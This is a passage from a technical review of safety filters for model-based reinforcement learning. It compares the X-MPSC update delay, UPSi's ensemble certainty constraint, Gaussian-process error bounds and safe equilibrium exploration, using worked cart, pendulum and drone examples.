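From epoch 22, plans can end at states that the learner reached during training. States that become reachable as a result enter the data in epoch 22 at the earliest, and plans can end at them from epoch 43. A third round of growth would begin in epoch 64, after training has finished. The data from epochs 30 to 50 still train the model and the policy but never affect the terminal set.

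Round k of growth can begin no earlier than epoch 1 + k(δ + 1). On the 50-unit track with a sound brake, three successive runs had speed limits of 2, 4 and 6. With δ = 20, the limit could not rise to 4 before epoch 22 or to 6 before epoch 43. Without a delay, it could reach 6 by epoch 3.

### What the delay can correct

Delaying updates gives the model time to learn about a region before plans may end there. Gronauer and colleagues argue that the terminal set must grow at an appropriate speed. While the terminal set is unchanged, the learner keeps visiting the states within its reach, and the model becomes more accurate there.

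The delay can interrupt this loop for the cart with the worn brake. Suppose the learner labels (7, 2) feasible in epoch 1, and the cart then brakes a few times at low speed during the next 20 epochs. The learner uses this data to correct the model, since the brake is only half as strong as the model had predicted. When (7, 2) enters the terminal set in epoch 22, the filter rejects a full push at (1, 2) because the corrected model predicts that braking from (3, 3) leads to (8.5, 2), outside the hull. Without the delay, the filter could have accepted that push in epoch 2.

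But waiting helps only if the learner meanwhile collects data from states where it has few, because exploitation tends to happen there. More runs through the same states mainly improve the model at those states. If the cart never brakes during the delay, the model still predicts a reduction of 1 in epoch 22, and the loop resumes 20 epochs late. An ensemble doesn't solve this either. Five networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way, in which case X-MPSC finds all five tubes acceptable.

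#### The first error and the stored label

The delay cannot prevent the first error. The filter allows the cart's move to (7, 2) while the starting set is still in use, so the cart reaches that state in epoch 1 whatever the value of δ. If the run continues, the cart crashes in the same epoch.

The delay also doesn't remove the wrong label. In the algorithm as written, the learner stores the label with the state and never checks it again. The data set only grows, so a state that has entered the hull stays in it. Even if the cart crashes right after (7, 2), the label remains, because the filter did find a plan there. The state then enters the terminal set in epoch 22, even though the model may by then be good enough to reject it.

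A wrong terminal set is dangerous even if the model is now perfect. Suppose the learner's model has the correct strength for the worn brake, and the learner proposes half a push at (1, 2) in epoch 22. The filter finds a plan through (3, 2.5) and (5.5, 2) to (7.5, 1.5). All three predictions are correct, and the last state lies inside the hull because (7, 2) is one of its corners, so the filter accepts the push. But the cart can then no longer stop in time, because full braking takes it from 7.5 to 9, 10 and 10.5. If (7, 2) had been removed from the record, the hull would have ended at (5, 2) on that side, and the filter would have rejected the push.

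In this example, the delay makes the error smaller. The cart would need half a unit beyond the wall to stop, compared with 3.5 units after the full push. It still crashes, and waiting longer would only postpone the crash.

Gronauer and colleagues' safety argument does not use the delay. If its assumptions about the ensemble and the terminal set hold, the filter is safe with any δ. The delay is a heuristic for when those assumptions might fail, so its benefit has to be tested in experiments.

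### The pendulum study

Gronauer and colleagues varied four settings on their pendulum task, in which the learner has to swing a pendulum up from its hanging position without entering a forbidden range of angles. They tried every combination of these values:

- 1, 3 or 5 networks in the ensemble
- a horizon of 5, 7 or 9 steps
- a delay of 5, 10 or 20 epochs
- with or without the rough physics model.

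This gives 54 configurations, and they ran five trials of each. For each value of a setting, they averaged over all the configurations that used it, so each delay's result is the average of 90 runs across 18 configurations. This avoids picking the other settings to make a result look good.

Longer delays led to fewer constraint violations and less reward. Larger ensembles also reduced violations. The physics model cut violations by about a factor of ten on average. This suggests that model errors caused most of the violations, but it does not show how the delay reduced them.

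The paper plots the delay's effect but does not give its size in numbers. A more serious limitation is that the smallest delay was 5, so the study compares shorter delays with longer ones but does not directly show whether a delay is better than none.

#### Less exploitation or slower growth?

A learner can break fewer constraints because its plans are more reliable or because it visits fewer new states. The delays in the study allow very different amounts of growth. Training on the pendulum lasted 200 epochs, so the formula for the start of each round gives the following limits.

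| Delay δ | Most rounds of growth in 200 epochs | Violations if each round caused two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 66 |
| 10 | 18 | 36 |
| 20 | 9 | 18 |

The last column is hypothetical and shows that violations would fall steeply with longer delays even if the model were equally unreliable in every round. The real pendulum may have needed far fewer rounds to reach all the states that matter, and then this effect would be weaker.

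The loss of reward is consistent with slower growth, because the pendulum cannot swing up until the filter lets it move far enough from its starting states. The delay could also have reduced exploitation, but the study's results would look much the same if it only slowed the learner down.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The main comparison would need two learners whose terminal sets grow equally fast. One uses a delay of 20 epochs. The other uses the newest estimate, but shrinks it towards the starting set until its area matches that of the delayed learner's set in the same epoch. If the delayed learner breaks fewer constraints, waiting has a benefit beyond keeping the set small. Comparing the delayed learner with a third learner that has neither a delay nor a size limit would show the total effect of the delay.

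The experimenter should also count wrong labels directly. In a simulator, one can start the system at each newly labelled state, run the stored plan and check whether the system reaches the terminal set without a violation. Continuing the simulation from the plan's last state would show whether the terminal set was safe there. Both checks matter because the cart's half push began with a plan that worked exactly as predicted but ended in a state from which the cart could not stop.

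Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal whether a policy exploits the model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) does this for rewards on a two-link pendulum swing-up task. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the predicted and actual returns differed little, which suggests that the policy was not exploiting the model. For safety, one can compare the predicted and actual distances to the nearest constraint. If these differ more for the plans the filter selects than for random plans from the same states, the search is favouring plans for which the model is less accurate.

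A final test would replace the filter's learned model with the true dynamics. *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* uses this kind of substitution to measure how much a perfect model would improve a learning algorithm. In X-MPSC, the filter could then no longer exploit model errors, so any remaining violations would have other causes, such as solver failures or unsafe states inside the hull. If a longer delay still reduced violations, that part of the delay's effect could not come from preventing exploitation.

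| Measurement | If waiting reduces exploitation | If the delay only slows growth |
|---|---|---|
| Violations when both sets grow equally fast | Fewer with the delay | About the same |
| Share of new labels that are wrong, at equal set size | Lower with the delay | About the same |
| Excess error in the plans the filter selects | Smaller with the delay | About the same |
| Effect of the delay when the filter has the true dynamics | Much weaker | Depends on the remaining causes |

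Gronauer and colleagues could use their existing runs to get a first indication of whether slower growth of the terminal set is the whole explanation. If it is, the curves for the three delays would lie close together when violations are plotted against the size of the terminal set instead of training time.

### Does X-MPSC have a mechanism against exploitation?

Frauenknecht and colleagues, who developed the competing filter UPSi, argue that X-MPSC's tubes are only heuristic because the method doesn't account for model exploitation, which can occur where the model is very uncertain. UPSi adds a constraint that keeps plans in regions where the ensemble's predictions largely agree.

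This seems too strong a description of X-MPSC, which uses the delay but also rejects a plan if even one network in the ensemble predicts a crash. Larger ensembles reduced violations in the pendulum study. Gronauer and colleagues also expect the terminal set to keep the learner near its data, since the system must always be able to return to that set.

But none of these measures stops the filter from planning through a region where the networks disagree. A plan passes if all the tubes satisfy the constraints, however far apart the tubes are. Frauenknecht and colleagues are right that X-MPSC has no explicit limit on uncertainty.

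They tested both filters on three tasks and report how often each found no plan during training.

| Task | Steps without a plan, X-MPSC | Steps without a plan, UPSi |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.56% | 0.04% |
| Cart-pole | 7.15% | 0.75% |
| Drone | 0.65% | 0.42% |

A filter that exploits errors in its model should find plans too easily, but a false approval can lead to a state from which it can find no plan. After the filter had approved (7, 2), the cart with the worn brake arrived at (9, 1.5), from which no plan exists even in the faulty model. False approvals could therefore explain why X-MPSC failed to find plans more often than UPSi. UPSi also corrected the learner more often than X-MPSC did. In tests on the drone after training, it changed between 81 and 100 per cent of actions, depending on the run, compared with 0 to 39 per cent for X-MPSC.

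These figures are consistent with exploitation in X-MPSC but do not establish it, because the two filters also differ in their tubes, horizons, solvers and how they build the terminal set. Frauenknecht and colleagues say only that the missing mechanism is the likely reason X-MPSC had more violations.

The comparison does suggest that the delay was not enough. Frauenknecht and colleagues ran X-MPSC with the settings its developers had reported as best, which for the cart-pole task presumably included δ = 20. However, they trained for 200 epochs instead of 50, so the terminal set could grow on nine occasions instead of two. The protection from a delay measured in epochs thus depends on the length of training, and the best value in one experiment may be a poor choice in another.

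### Slowly updated target networks

Many deep reinforcement-learning algorithms also use an old estimate on purpose. They train a value network towards targets that depend on its own predictions, so an error can feed back into the next update. To slow this feedback, they compute the targets with a *target network*, a copy that follows the main network gradually:

new target weights = (1 − τ) × old target weights + τ × current weights.

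With τ = 0.01, the target network's original weights contribute 37 per cent after 100 updates and less than 1 per cent after 500. If the main network corrects an error, the target network eventually does too.

Like a target network, X-MPSC's delay slows the feedback between an estimate and the data collected with it. But X-MPSC never removes states from the terminal set, so the set in epoch 50 still contains every state that was wrongly included in epoch 30. Removing old labels after a time, or replacing them with new ones, would make the method more like a target network. Even then, the comparison would offer limited reassurance, because target networks make training more stable but do not ensure that the values are correct.

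### Rechecking old states

The learner could instead run the filter again from each stored state with the current model, and keep only those from which a plan still exists. Once the model includes the worn brake's true strength, this removes (7, 2) immediately, because the cart would pass the wall even under full braking.

The learner has to recheck states outwards from the starting set, accepting a state only if its plan ends among states that have already passed. Otherwise, if (7, 2) is still in the terminal set when the learner rechecks (3, 2.5), then (3, 2.5) passes because its plan ends inside the false hull.

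This is cautious and can discard safe states. The cart with the worn brake needs four steps to stop from (5, 2), so with a horizon of 3 it can't reach the starting set from there. The state is safe but fails the first round of checks, and it returns to the safe set only if suitable states between it and the starting set pass first. A recheck also depends on the current model, which retraining may have made worse in places. The learner should therefore change the terminal set only between runs, so that the filter doesn't lose the end point of a plan it is relying on.

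Rechecking 10,000 stored states would take about two hours on a single processor core, based on the 0.6 to 0.9 seconds that Gronauer and colleagues measured for one planning problem with five networks and a horizon of 5. Only the corners of the hull determine its shape, so the learner could check just those, and checking 50 would take less than a minute. But removing a corner exposes new ones, which the learner would have to check in turn.

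UPSi does not recheck old states either, because it assumes that old plans remain valid. It does exclude states recorded within a set distance of the point where a run was cut short. This distance is 25 on the pendulum and 50 on the other tasks, presumably in time steps. The rule would remove (7, 2) from the cart's record because the run ended there or soon afterwards, but it would also remove the five safe states before it.

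Rechecking old labels would make better use of the delay. With δ = 20, the learner could recheck the states from epoch 1 just before they enter the terminal set in epoch 22, using a model trained on 20 more epochs of data. X-MPSC as written uses this better model to check new plans but not to revise old labels. A recheck still would not prevent the cart's first trip to (7, 2), because the learner can recheck a state only after the filter has let the cart go there.

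## Can the planner be confined to the region the model knows?

The filter would have to detect that its model has no data on hard braking before approving the plan to prevent the cart's first trip to (7, 2). UPSi attempts this with an extra constraint that every step of a plan must lie in the *certain set*, the set of state-action pairs at which the filter estimates that the model is accurate enough for planning.

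### Noise and lack of data

A prediction can be uncertain because the system is noisy or because the learner lacks data. Uncertainty from noise is called *aleatoric*. If gusts of wind change the cart's speed at random, no amount of data will make its next speed fully predictable. Uncertainty from lack of data is called *epistemic*. If the learner has never braked from speed 4, it does not know what will happen, but a few trials would be enough to find out. Frauenknecht and colleagues note in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* that epistemic uncertainty vanishes in the limit of infinite data.

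A filter can allow for noise by widening the tube. It should preferably keep the plan out of regions where data are lacking, because it cannot determine how wide the tube should be there.

A *probabilistic ensemble* estimates both kinds of uncertainty. Each network predicts a mean m and a variance S for the next state x'. With one state variable, training minimises the average of

(x' − m)²/S + log S.

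The first term penalises errors, but less when the network predicts a large variance. The second penalises large variances. If the squared errors average 0.04, the sum is smallest at S = 0.04, so the network learns how strong the noise is. The networks start from different random weights. Where data are dense, they should all learn nearly the same means, but elsewhere they may disagree. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty: the average of the networks' variances measures the noise, and the variance of their means measures the lack of data.

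For example, suppose five networks predict that full braking from speed 4 leads to speeds of 2.85, 2.95, 3, 3.05 and 3.15, each with a variance of 0.04. The noise is 0.04, and the variance of the five means, their *disagreement*, is 0.01.

### Why networks can agree and still be wrong

X-MPSC requires every network's tube to satisfy the constraints and end in the terminal set, but it does not calculate the networks' disagreement. For this to be safe, Gronauer and colleagues assume that the real state always lies in one of the tubes or between them. The constraint set and the terminal set are convex, so they contain every weighted average of states from the tubes, including the states between them. The rule can therefore fail only if the real system leaves the range that the networks span.

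Suppose the worn brake reduces the cart's speed by 0.5, and the five networks predict reductions of 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.4. Predictions this far apart show that the networks lack data. But X-MPSC accepts any plan that works for all five, including one that needs a reduction of at least 0.6, which the real brake can't provide.

Adding networks makes this less likely. If each network independently had an even chance of overestimating the brake, five networks would all do so in one case out of 32, and ten in one out of 1,024. However, a single network's wrong prediction can block a good plan, so larger ensembles are more conservative. Gronauer and colleagues also concede that their accuracy assumption is very strong.

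In reality the errors are not independent, because the networks share their data, architecture and training method. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that measuring disagreement does not involve comparing new inputs with the training inputs. Networks can therefore agree far from any data. Suppose the worn brake works normally up to half strength but provides no extra braking beyond that. If the cart has only braked gently, all five networks may extend the straight-line trend in their data and predict that full braking reduces the speed by 1. The plan would then pass both X-MPSC's check and a limit on disagreement.

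### UPSi's certainty ratio

For one state variable, Frauenknecht and colleagues measure certainty by the ratio

c = noise / (noise + disagreement),

where both quantities are variances. The certain set contains every state-action pair with c ≥ ξ, where ξ is a threshold that the designer chooses. In the braking example, c = 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. The pair belongs to the certain set if ξ is 0.7, but not if it is 0.9. If more braking data reduced the disagreement to 0.004, c would rise to 0.91 and the pair would pass both thresholds.

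A simpler approach is to limit the disagreement itself. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off imagined trajectories where the predictions of any two networks differ by more than a fixed amount. On a simulated arm, the planner without this cut-off did worse than the policy it was supposed to improve. A fixed limit has to be set for the units of the state, whereas UPSi's ratio always lies between 0 and 1. But the ratio allows larger errors in noisier systems. With a noise variance of 0.4, a disagreement of 0.1 also gives 0.8, although the networks' predictions are now about three times as far apart. In an almost noiseless system, even a harmless disagreement can fail the test.

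UPSi also combines the networks' variances using their harmonic mean, which is unusual. If two networks predict variances of 0.04 and 0.12, the ordinary average is 0.08, but the harmonic mean is 0.06. The lower value makes the certainty test stricter and the tube narrower.

With several state variables, c becomes the average

c = (1/n) tr[ Σ̄ (Σ̄ + Σ̂)⁻¹ ],

where n is the number of variables, Σ̄ the noise covariance, Σ̂ the covariance of the networks' means, and tr the sum of the diagonal entries. If the disagreements in different variables are uncorrelated, this is just the average of the separate ratios. An average can hide a variable about which the model knows almost nothing. On the cart-pole task, which has four state variables, ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 0 average 0.75, which passes the threshold of 0.7 that Frauenknecht and colleagues use there. On the drone, eleven ratios of 1 and one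 of 0 average 0.92, which passes their threshold of 0.9. A filter could require every variable to pass separately, but it would then reject more plans.

### A test at each step instead of a delay

The constraint adds one line to the filter's problem:

(z_k, a_k) ∈ C for k = 0, …, N − 1,

where C is the certain set. The rest of the tube must be certain too, not just its centre. If c changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance, and no state-action pair in the tube is farther than r_k from the planned one, it is enough to require

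c(z_k, a_k) − ℓ r_k ≥ ξ.

With c = 0.8, ℓ = 0.5 and r_k = 0.1, the lowest possible ratio in the tube is 0.75, which is still above a threshold of 0.7.

Frauenknecht and colleagues print a slightly different constraint, which requires a ball of radius ℓr_k around the planned pair to lie in the certain set. If ℓ is less than 1, the tube may be larger than this ball, so the edge of the tube could lie outside the certain set. Subtracting ℓr_k from the ratio, as in the last step of their proof, avoids the problem.

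This test depends on what the model has learned, whereas X-MPSC's delay depends on how many epochs have passed. If the networks' predictions for full braking differ, the filter rejects the plan to brake hard from (7, 2) in the first epoch, so the constraint can prevent the first error. As soon as the predictions agree, the filter can use hard braking.

The learner cannot get the missing data by trying a hard stop far from the wall, because the constraint also applies to the first action, the one the machine carries out. The learner has to brake slightly harder than before, retrain the model on the result and repeat. A threshold close to 1 may make these steps so small that each one improves the model very little.

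### What UPSi's theorem proves

The theorem states that UPSi's tube contains every state the real system could reach under the planned actions and feedback. It relies on three assumptions, besides a known bound on the noise:

- Within the certain set, the model's average prediction is correct.
- Within the certain set, no network underestimates the noise.
- The dynamics, the strength of the noise and the certainty ratio vary smoothly, and the designer knows limits on how fast they do so.

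UPSi's growing terminal set rests on the assumption that the certain set never shrinks and the noise estimates only get tighter. The proof of recursive feasibility needs this assumption, but the theorem does not.

With one state variable, the tube is an interval around the planned state, and its half-width r grows according to

r' = |F| r + √ε σ + e.

F is the factor by which the feedback and the dynamics stretch a small deviation in one step. The standard deviation of the noise is σ, and no disturbance exceeds √ε standard deviations. The last term, e, covers the error from treating the dynamics as linear and the noise as constant across the tube. Without feedback it is

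e = ℓ₁ r²/2 + ℓ₂ √ε r,

where ℓ₁ limits how sharply the dynamics curve and ℓ₂ how fast the noise changes. The proof starts from the measured state, where r = 0, and shows that if the tube contains the real state at one step, it also does so at the next.

Disagreement does not appear in this formula because the theorem assumes the model is correct on average wherever a plan may go. But the threshold allows some disagreement. The standard deviation of the networks' predictions can be 65 per cent of the noise's when ξ = 0.7, and 33 per cent when ξ = 0.9. In practice, a generous bound on the noise may absorb the resulting errors, but the theorem does not account for them.

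More fundamentally, the theorem assumes that agreement between the networks means accuracy. Frauenknecht and colleagues justify this by assuming that the networks have enough capacity to represent the dynamics. The theorem shows how to build a safe tube if agreement does mean accuracy, which would not be true for the cart whose networks all continue the same straight line.

#### The check against 100,000 trajectories

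Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the tube on a simulated cart-pole with bounded noise. They trained five networks on 30,000 rollouts to get a highly accurate model, predicted a tube from one starting state, and simulated the system 100,000 times from that state. Every trajectory stayed inside the tube.

The test supports the calculation more than the assumptions behind it. The noise bound and smoothness limits were known, and the model was assumed to be inside its certain set. The simulated trajectories are also a weaker check than their number suggests, because a tube must contain even the path on which every disturbance pushes the same way, and random simulations hardly ever produce that path. A simpler tube with no guarantee also matched the simulated trajectories well.

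### What the reinforcement-learning version leaves out

Frauenknecht and colleagues use that simpler tube when they combine UPSi with reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that this and their other simplifications break the formal guarantee:

- The tube leaves out e and adds the variances of successive disturbances instead of their largest possible effects. If deviations neither grow nor shrink (F = 1), its half-width after nine steps is three times that of a single step, whereas the worst case is nine times.
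- Only the planned state and action have to be certain, and the filter does not check the rest of the tube.
- The solver may violate even the certainty constraint at a high penalty.
- As described earlier, the plans have no feedback, the terminal set is a convex approximation, and the fallback can end in an unchecked action.

They advise choosing ξ close to 1 and a noise bound that covers, for example, 99 per cent of a Gaussian distribution. Some of the settings they found by grid search are looser.

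| Task | State variables | Threshold ξ | Share of a Gaussian that the noise bound covers | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.9 | 70% | 10 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.7 | 95% | 15 |
| Drone | 12 | 0.9 | 40% | 9 |

If the drone's next state followed the predicted distribution, it would fall outside the one-step ellipsoid 60 per cent of the time. The drone can still be safe if the networks overestimate the noise or the plan keeps well away from the limits, but the theorem does not guarantee its safety in those cases. The grid search is also a problem because, on a real machine, each poor setting could cause crashes before the designer found a good one.

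### What Gaussian processes can prove

A Gaussian process compares each new input with the training data. It does this through a kernel, a function that gives how strongly the values at two points are related. A common kernel equals exp(−d²/2) at distance d. With this kernel and a single measurement whose noise variance is 0.01, the predicted variance is 0.01 at the measured point, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. Far from the data, the model returns to its initial uncertainty without needing several models to disagree.

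The guarantees for Gaussian-process tubes rest on the error bound βσ, which holds with probability at least 1 − p. In the version that Dubied and colleagues use, with a regularisation parameter s of at most 1, the factor is

β = B + (R/s) √( ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/p) ).

B limits the size and roughness of the unknown function, as measured by the kernel. R limits the measurement noise, and K is a matrix with the kernel's value for every pair of data points. Requiring a very small failure probability p increases β only slightly. If B = 1, R = s and the logarithm of the determinant is 20, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001 raises β from 6.0 to 6.8.

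UPSi's theorem assumes accuracy inside the certain set, whereas with this bound, accuracy follows from assumptions about the unknown function. But the designer must choose a suitable kernel and know B and R. Dubied and colleagues say it is generally hard to find a value of B that is rigorous but not too cautious, and suggest estimating a lower limit from data and adding a margin. They assume β = 3 in their own simulation, so it also lacks the proven guarantee.

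*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) describes the same divide. Its theory requires a model whose error bounds hold with high probability. Dynamics that are smooth enough for a known kernel meet this requirement. For neural networks, the paper points to methods that recalibrate one-step predictions. These methods rely on measured outcomes, so they are least reliable where the learner has not been.

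#### The cost of more data

Exact Gaussian process regression solves equations with the matrix K, which has a row and a column for every data point. Doubling the data quadruples the memory and makes the standard calculation take eight times as long. Dubied and colleagues start with 52 points and stop updating the model at 200. Even so, when the controller learned during the flight, evaluating the Gaussian processes took 80 of the 89 milliseconds in each solver iteration.

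UPSi's drone experiment began with 65,536 samples. An exact Gaussian process fitted to that many samples would need a matrix of about 34 gigabytes at double precision, and solving its equations would take about 35 million times as much computation as with 200 samples. Approximate Gaussian processes need less computation, but they lose some of the accuracy that makes the exact version attractive. A neural network takes the same time to make a prediction regardless of how much data it was trained on.

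### Are ensembles reliable far from their data?

A model is *calibrated* if its errors are as large as it predicts. For example, a calibrated model's 95 per cent intervals contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls ensembles the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty in neural networks. They beat approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks, including at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but their advantage shrinks if the individual networks are calibrated first.

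*HopCast* (2025) notes that a poorly calibrated model makes a planner too optimistic or too cautious. Its alternative to probabilistic ensembles earned more reward on two of four simulated control tasks (a pushing arm and a running robot), but the comparison did not measure safety.

The evidence from outside the training range is less reassuring. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) trained models of turbulent flow on one part of the input range and tested them on the rest. An exact Gaussian process represented its uncertainty best, followed by a deep ensemble and then an approximate Gaussian process. But the ensemble was overconfident at the border of the training data, where a safe learner has to decide whether to go further.

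The networks in some ensembles barely disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained graph networks, which process data about connected objects, made very similar predictions, even when the inputs shifted and the errors grew. The paper calls this *epistemic collapse*. The result may not apply to UPSi, whose networks have a different architecture, but it shows that different random starting weights do not guarantee useful disagreement.

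A third failure would distort both estimates in UPSi's ratio, c. *Position* (2025) shows on synthetic data that an ensemble with a systematic bias can overestimate the noise while underestimating the lack of data. Suppose both values should be 0.04, which gives a c of 0.5. If the networks attribute most of their error to noise, and estimate 0.075 for noise and 0.005 for lack of data, c rises to 0.94 and passes both of UPSi's thresholds. The inflated noise estimate widens the tube, which offers some protection, but the filter no longer detects that it lacks data.

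Networks that are too small to fit the dynamics can cause such a bias. Frauenknecht and colleagues used 64 neurons per layer when they checked the theorem, but only 16 in the reinforcement-learning experiments, even for the drone. The smaller networks keep planning manageable but make the assumption of sufficient capacity harder to defend.

Choosing the threshold from data does not remove the difficulty. Eisele and colleagues also restrict their model's simulated trajectories to a set where the model is considered certain, and they choose the set's two thresholds using heuristics based on the current training data. These data show how much disagreement is normal in familiar regions, but not whether disagreement will rise in unfamiliar ones.

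A designer could check this before the first run by holding back part of the backup controller's recordings. For the cart, the designer would train the ensemble only on gentle braking, then compare its predictions with the recorded hard stops. If many hard stops pass the certainty test but end outside the predicted ellipsoid, the threshold offers little protection. This check adds no risk to the machine, but it covers only manoeuvres the backup controller has already performed.

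## How far can the explored region grow?

To enlarge its safe set, a learner has to predict whether states and actions it has never tried are safe, but it can check its model only against manoeuvres it has already recorded. Data from inside the set help with these predictions only if the system behaves similarly in nearby states.

Suppose the learner measures a constraint margin of 0.6 at one state and knows that the margin changes by at most 3 per unit of distance (a Lipschitz constant of 3). The margin at distance d is at least 0.6 − 3d, so every state up to 0.2 away satisfies the constraint. If the learner moves 0.2 and measures a margin of 0.45 there, it can certify states another 0.15 away. A more cautious Lipschitz constant of 6 would cut the first step to 0.1. With no limit on the rate of change, the learner could not certify even the nearest state.

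The same reasoning extends a model of the dynamics. Suppose full braking at speed 2 removed 1 unit of speed, and the brake's effect is known to change by at most 0.1 per unit of speed. Full braking at speed 4 then removes at least 0.8 units. In the worst case the cart needs about 11.3 units of distance to stop from speed 4, so it may start from (−1.3, 4) but not yet from (0, 4). If it brakes from (−1.3, 4) and loses 1 unit of speed at every step, the learner can add (0, 4) as well.

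Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that growth always requires an inference of this kind. Suppose a learner has found the largest region that its model can certify. A new model can certify more only if it rules out a next state that the old model allowed for some state and action outside the region. But the learner collects all its data inside the region. Yang and colleagues conclude that the dynamics must be continuous in some form, though their proof does not strictly exclude other links between inside and outside. For example, if the designer knows the equations of motion except for one mass, measuring that mass in one place improves the predictions everywhere. An update delay of any length provides no such link.

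### The requirement of a way back

A state with a positive margin can still be unsafe, because the cart may already be moving too fast to stop. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause addressed this problem in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016). In their setting, the set of states is finite and the result of each action is known, but the constraint function is not, so the learner estimates it with a Gaussian process. The learner adds a state to its safe set only if the pessimistic estimate satisfies the constraint and it can reach the state and return through safe states.

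A predictive safety filter enforces a similar rule by allowing an action only if the system can still reach the terminal set within the prediction horizon.

The rule also limits how much the learner can ever explore. The learner will never explore a safe region on the far side of a dangerous one, or a valley that it could enter but not leave.

### Safe equilibrium exploration

Yang and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the learner knows the constraints but has only a rough model of the dynamics, with a set of possible next states for each state and action. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs that meets two conditions:

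- Every state in the zone satisfies the constraints.
- From every pair in the zone, every possible next state also belongs to the zone, with at least one action.

The zone includes actions because a state can be safe with one action and unsafe with another. The union of all feasible zones is also feasible, and Yang and colleagues call this union the *maximum feasible zone* under the model.

Their method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), repeats two steps:

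1. Find the maximum feasible zone under the current model.
2. Try every state-action pair in the zone and remove the next states that the results rule out. Inside the zone, only the observed next state remains. Outside it, the Lipschitz constant rules out next states that differ too much from those observed nearby.

The second step produces the *least uncertain model*, which keeps a next state only if some function consistent with the data, the initial model and the Lipschitz constant could produce it. Removing possible next states cannot break either condition for a feasible zone, so the zone never shrinks.

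The zone and the model have reached an *equilibrium* when a round changes neither. The zone is then the largest that can be certified with the model, and the model is the best that can be learned from data from the zone. Yang and colleagues prove that SEE reaches an equilibrium after finitely many rounds if there are finitely many states and actions. They also prove that the final model depends only on the initial model and the final zone, so it doesn't matter in what order the zone grew.

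A learner can reach an equilibrium before it has explored everything safe. Under the paper's definition, the maximum feasible zone of the true dynamics is always an equilibrium, because a learner that had explored all of it could neither extend it nor learn more from it. But SEE adds only what it can certify with its current model, so it stops at the smallest equilibrium.

#### Finding the zone and pruning the model

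To find the zone, SEE solves the equation

G(x, u) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γ max over x' of min over u' of G(x', u').

Here c(x) is 1 if x breaks a constraint and 0 otherwise. The maximum selects the worst possible next state x', and the minimum selects the learner's best reply. If the learner can delay a violation for at most k steps, G equals γ^k. If it can prevent a violation forever, G is zero, so the pairs with G = 0 make up the maximum feasible zone. As with the discounted reachability value, repeated updates converge to the only solution.

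Pruning the model outside the zone is harder. Yang and colleagues draw a graph with one vertex for each possible transition (x, u, x'). They connect two transitions from different state-action pairs if their next states are as close as the Lipschitz constant requires. A complete candidate for the true dynamics contains one transition for each of the n state-action pairs, and every two of these must be connected, so it forms a *clique* of size n. A transition that belongs to no clique of this size cannot be part of the true dynamics, so SEE should remove it.

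Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Yang and colleagues point out that a quick test for removable transitions would also solve this problem quickly for their graphs. The problem may be easier on their graphs than on graphs in general, since the connections come from distances, but Yang and colleagues know of no fast method.

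Their practical algorithm compares transitions two at a time. It removes a transition if, for some other state-action pair, no possible transition is connected to it, and repeats this until nothing changes. The test can miss some impossible transitions. For example, take three state-action pairs A, B and C, each at distance 1 from the others, with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and these possible next states:

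- A: −2, 0 or 2
- B: −2 or 1
- C: −1 or 2.

The value 0 for A passes because it is compatible with 1 for B and with −1 for C. But 1 and −1 are incompatible with each other, so no valid function gives 0 for A. Keeping such transitions can shrink the zone but cannot make it unsafe.

Even the approximation's running time can grow as n³m³, where each pair has up to m possible next states. Doubling the resolution of a grid with two state variables and one action variable multiplies n by 8 and n³ by 512.

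#### What the experiments found

The three test systems were the cart on a grid, a pendulum, and a unicycle that moves at constant speed and must steer around an obstacle. The cart has whole-number positions from −20 to 20, speeds from −15 to 15 and pushes from −2 to 2. The learner's initial model of the cart gave each next state only to within a distance of 2, except near the origin, where the model was exact.

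| System and setting | Rounds | Share of the true maximum zone explored |
|---|---|---|
| Cart, L = 1.73 (the true value) | 8 | 100% |
| Cart, L = 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Cart, L = 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| Pendulum, L = 3 | 14 | 52% |
| Pendulum, L = 4 | 1 | 8.6% |
| Unicycle, L = 3 | 10 | 95.8% |

Yang and colleagues report no constraint violations, but overestimating the cart's Lipschitz constant, L, by 16 per cent almost stopped exploration. The grid probably makes the drop in exploration more abrupt. One measurement leaves at most nine possible next states for an adjacent pair for any L from 1.73 to just below 2, but up to 13 at L = 2.

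The initial knowledge mattered just as much. On the cart, the learner explored the whole zone when it initially knew 39 of the 6,355 state-action pairs exactly, but stopped at 0.44 per cent when it knew only 15. Making the initial model five times as uncertain about the other pairs only raised the number of rounds from 8 to 11. On the pendulum, about half the zone remained unexplored. The experiments do not show whether this was because no safe learner could have certified that half or because the approximate pruning kept too many transitions.

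When a machine's Lipschitz constant is unknown, Yang and colleagues suggest starting with an overestimate and lowering it until exploration succeeds. This is risky because exploration can also succeed with a value that is too low, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. They also describe estimating the constant statistically from the steepest changes in recorded data, but those data may not include the place where the dynamics change fastest.

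The theory also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, so trying an action once in a state shows what it will always do there. Finally, it assumes that the learner can start in any state it chooses, which lets SEE try every pair in the zone without planning a route to it. A simulator can place a cart at position −5 with speed 3, but a real cart has to reach that state from another one, and may not be able to.

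### Safe regions with a gap between them

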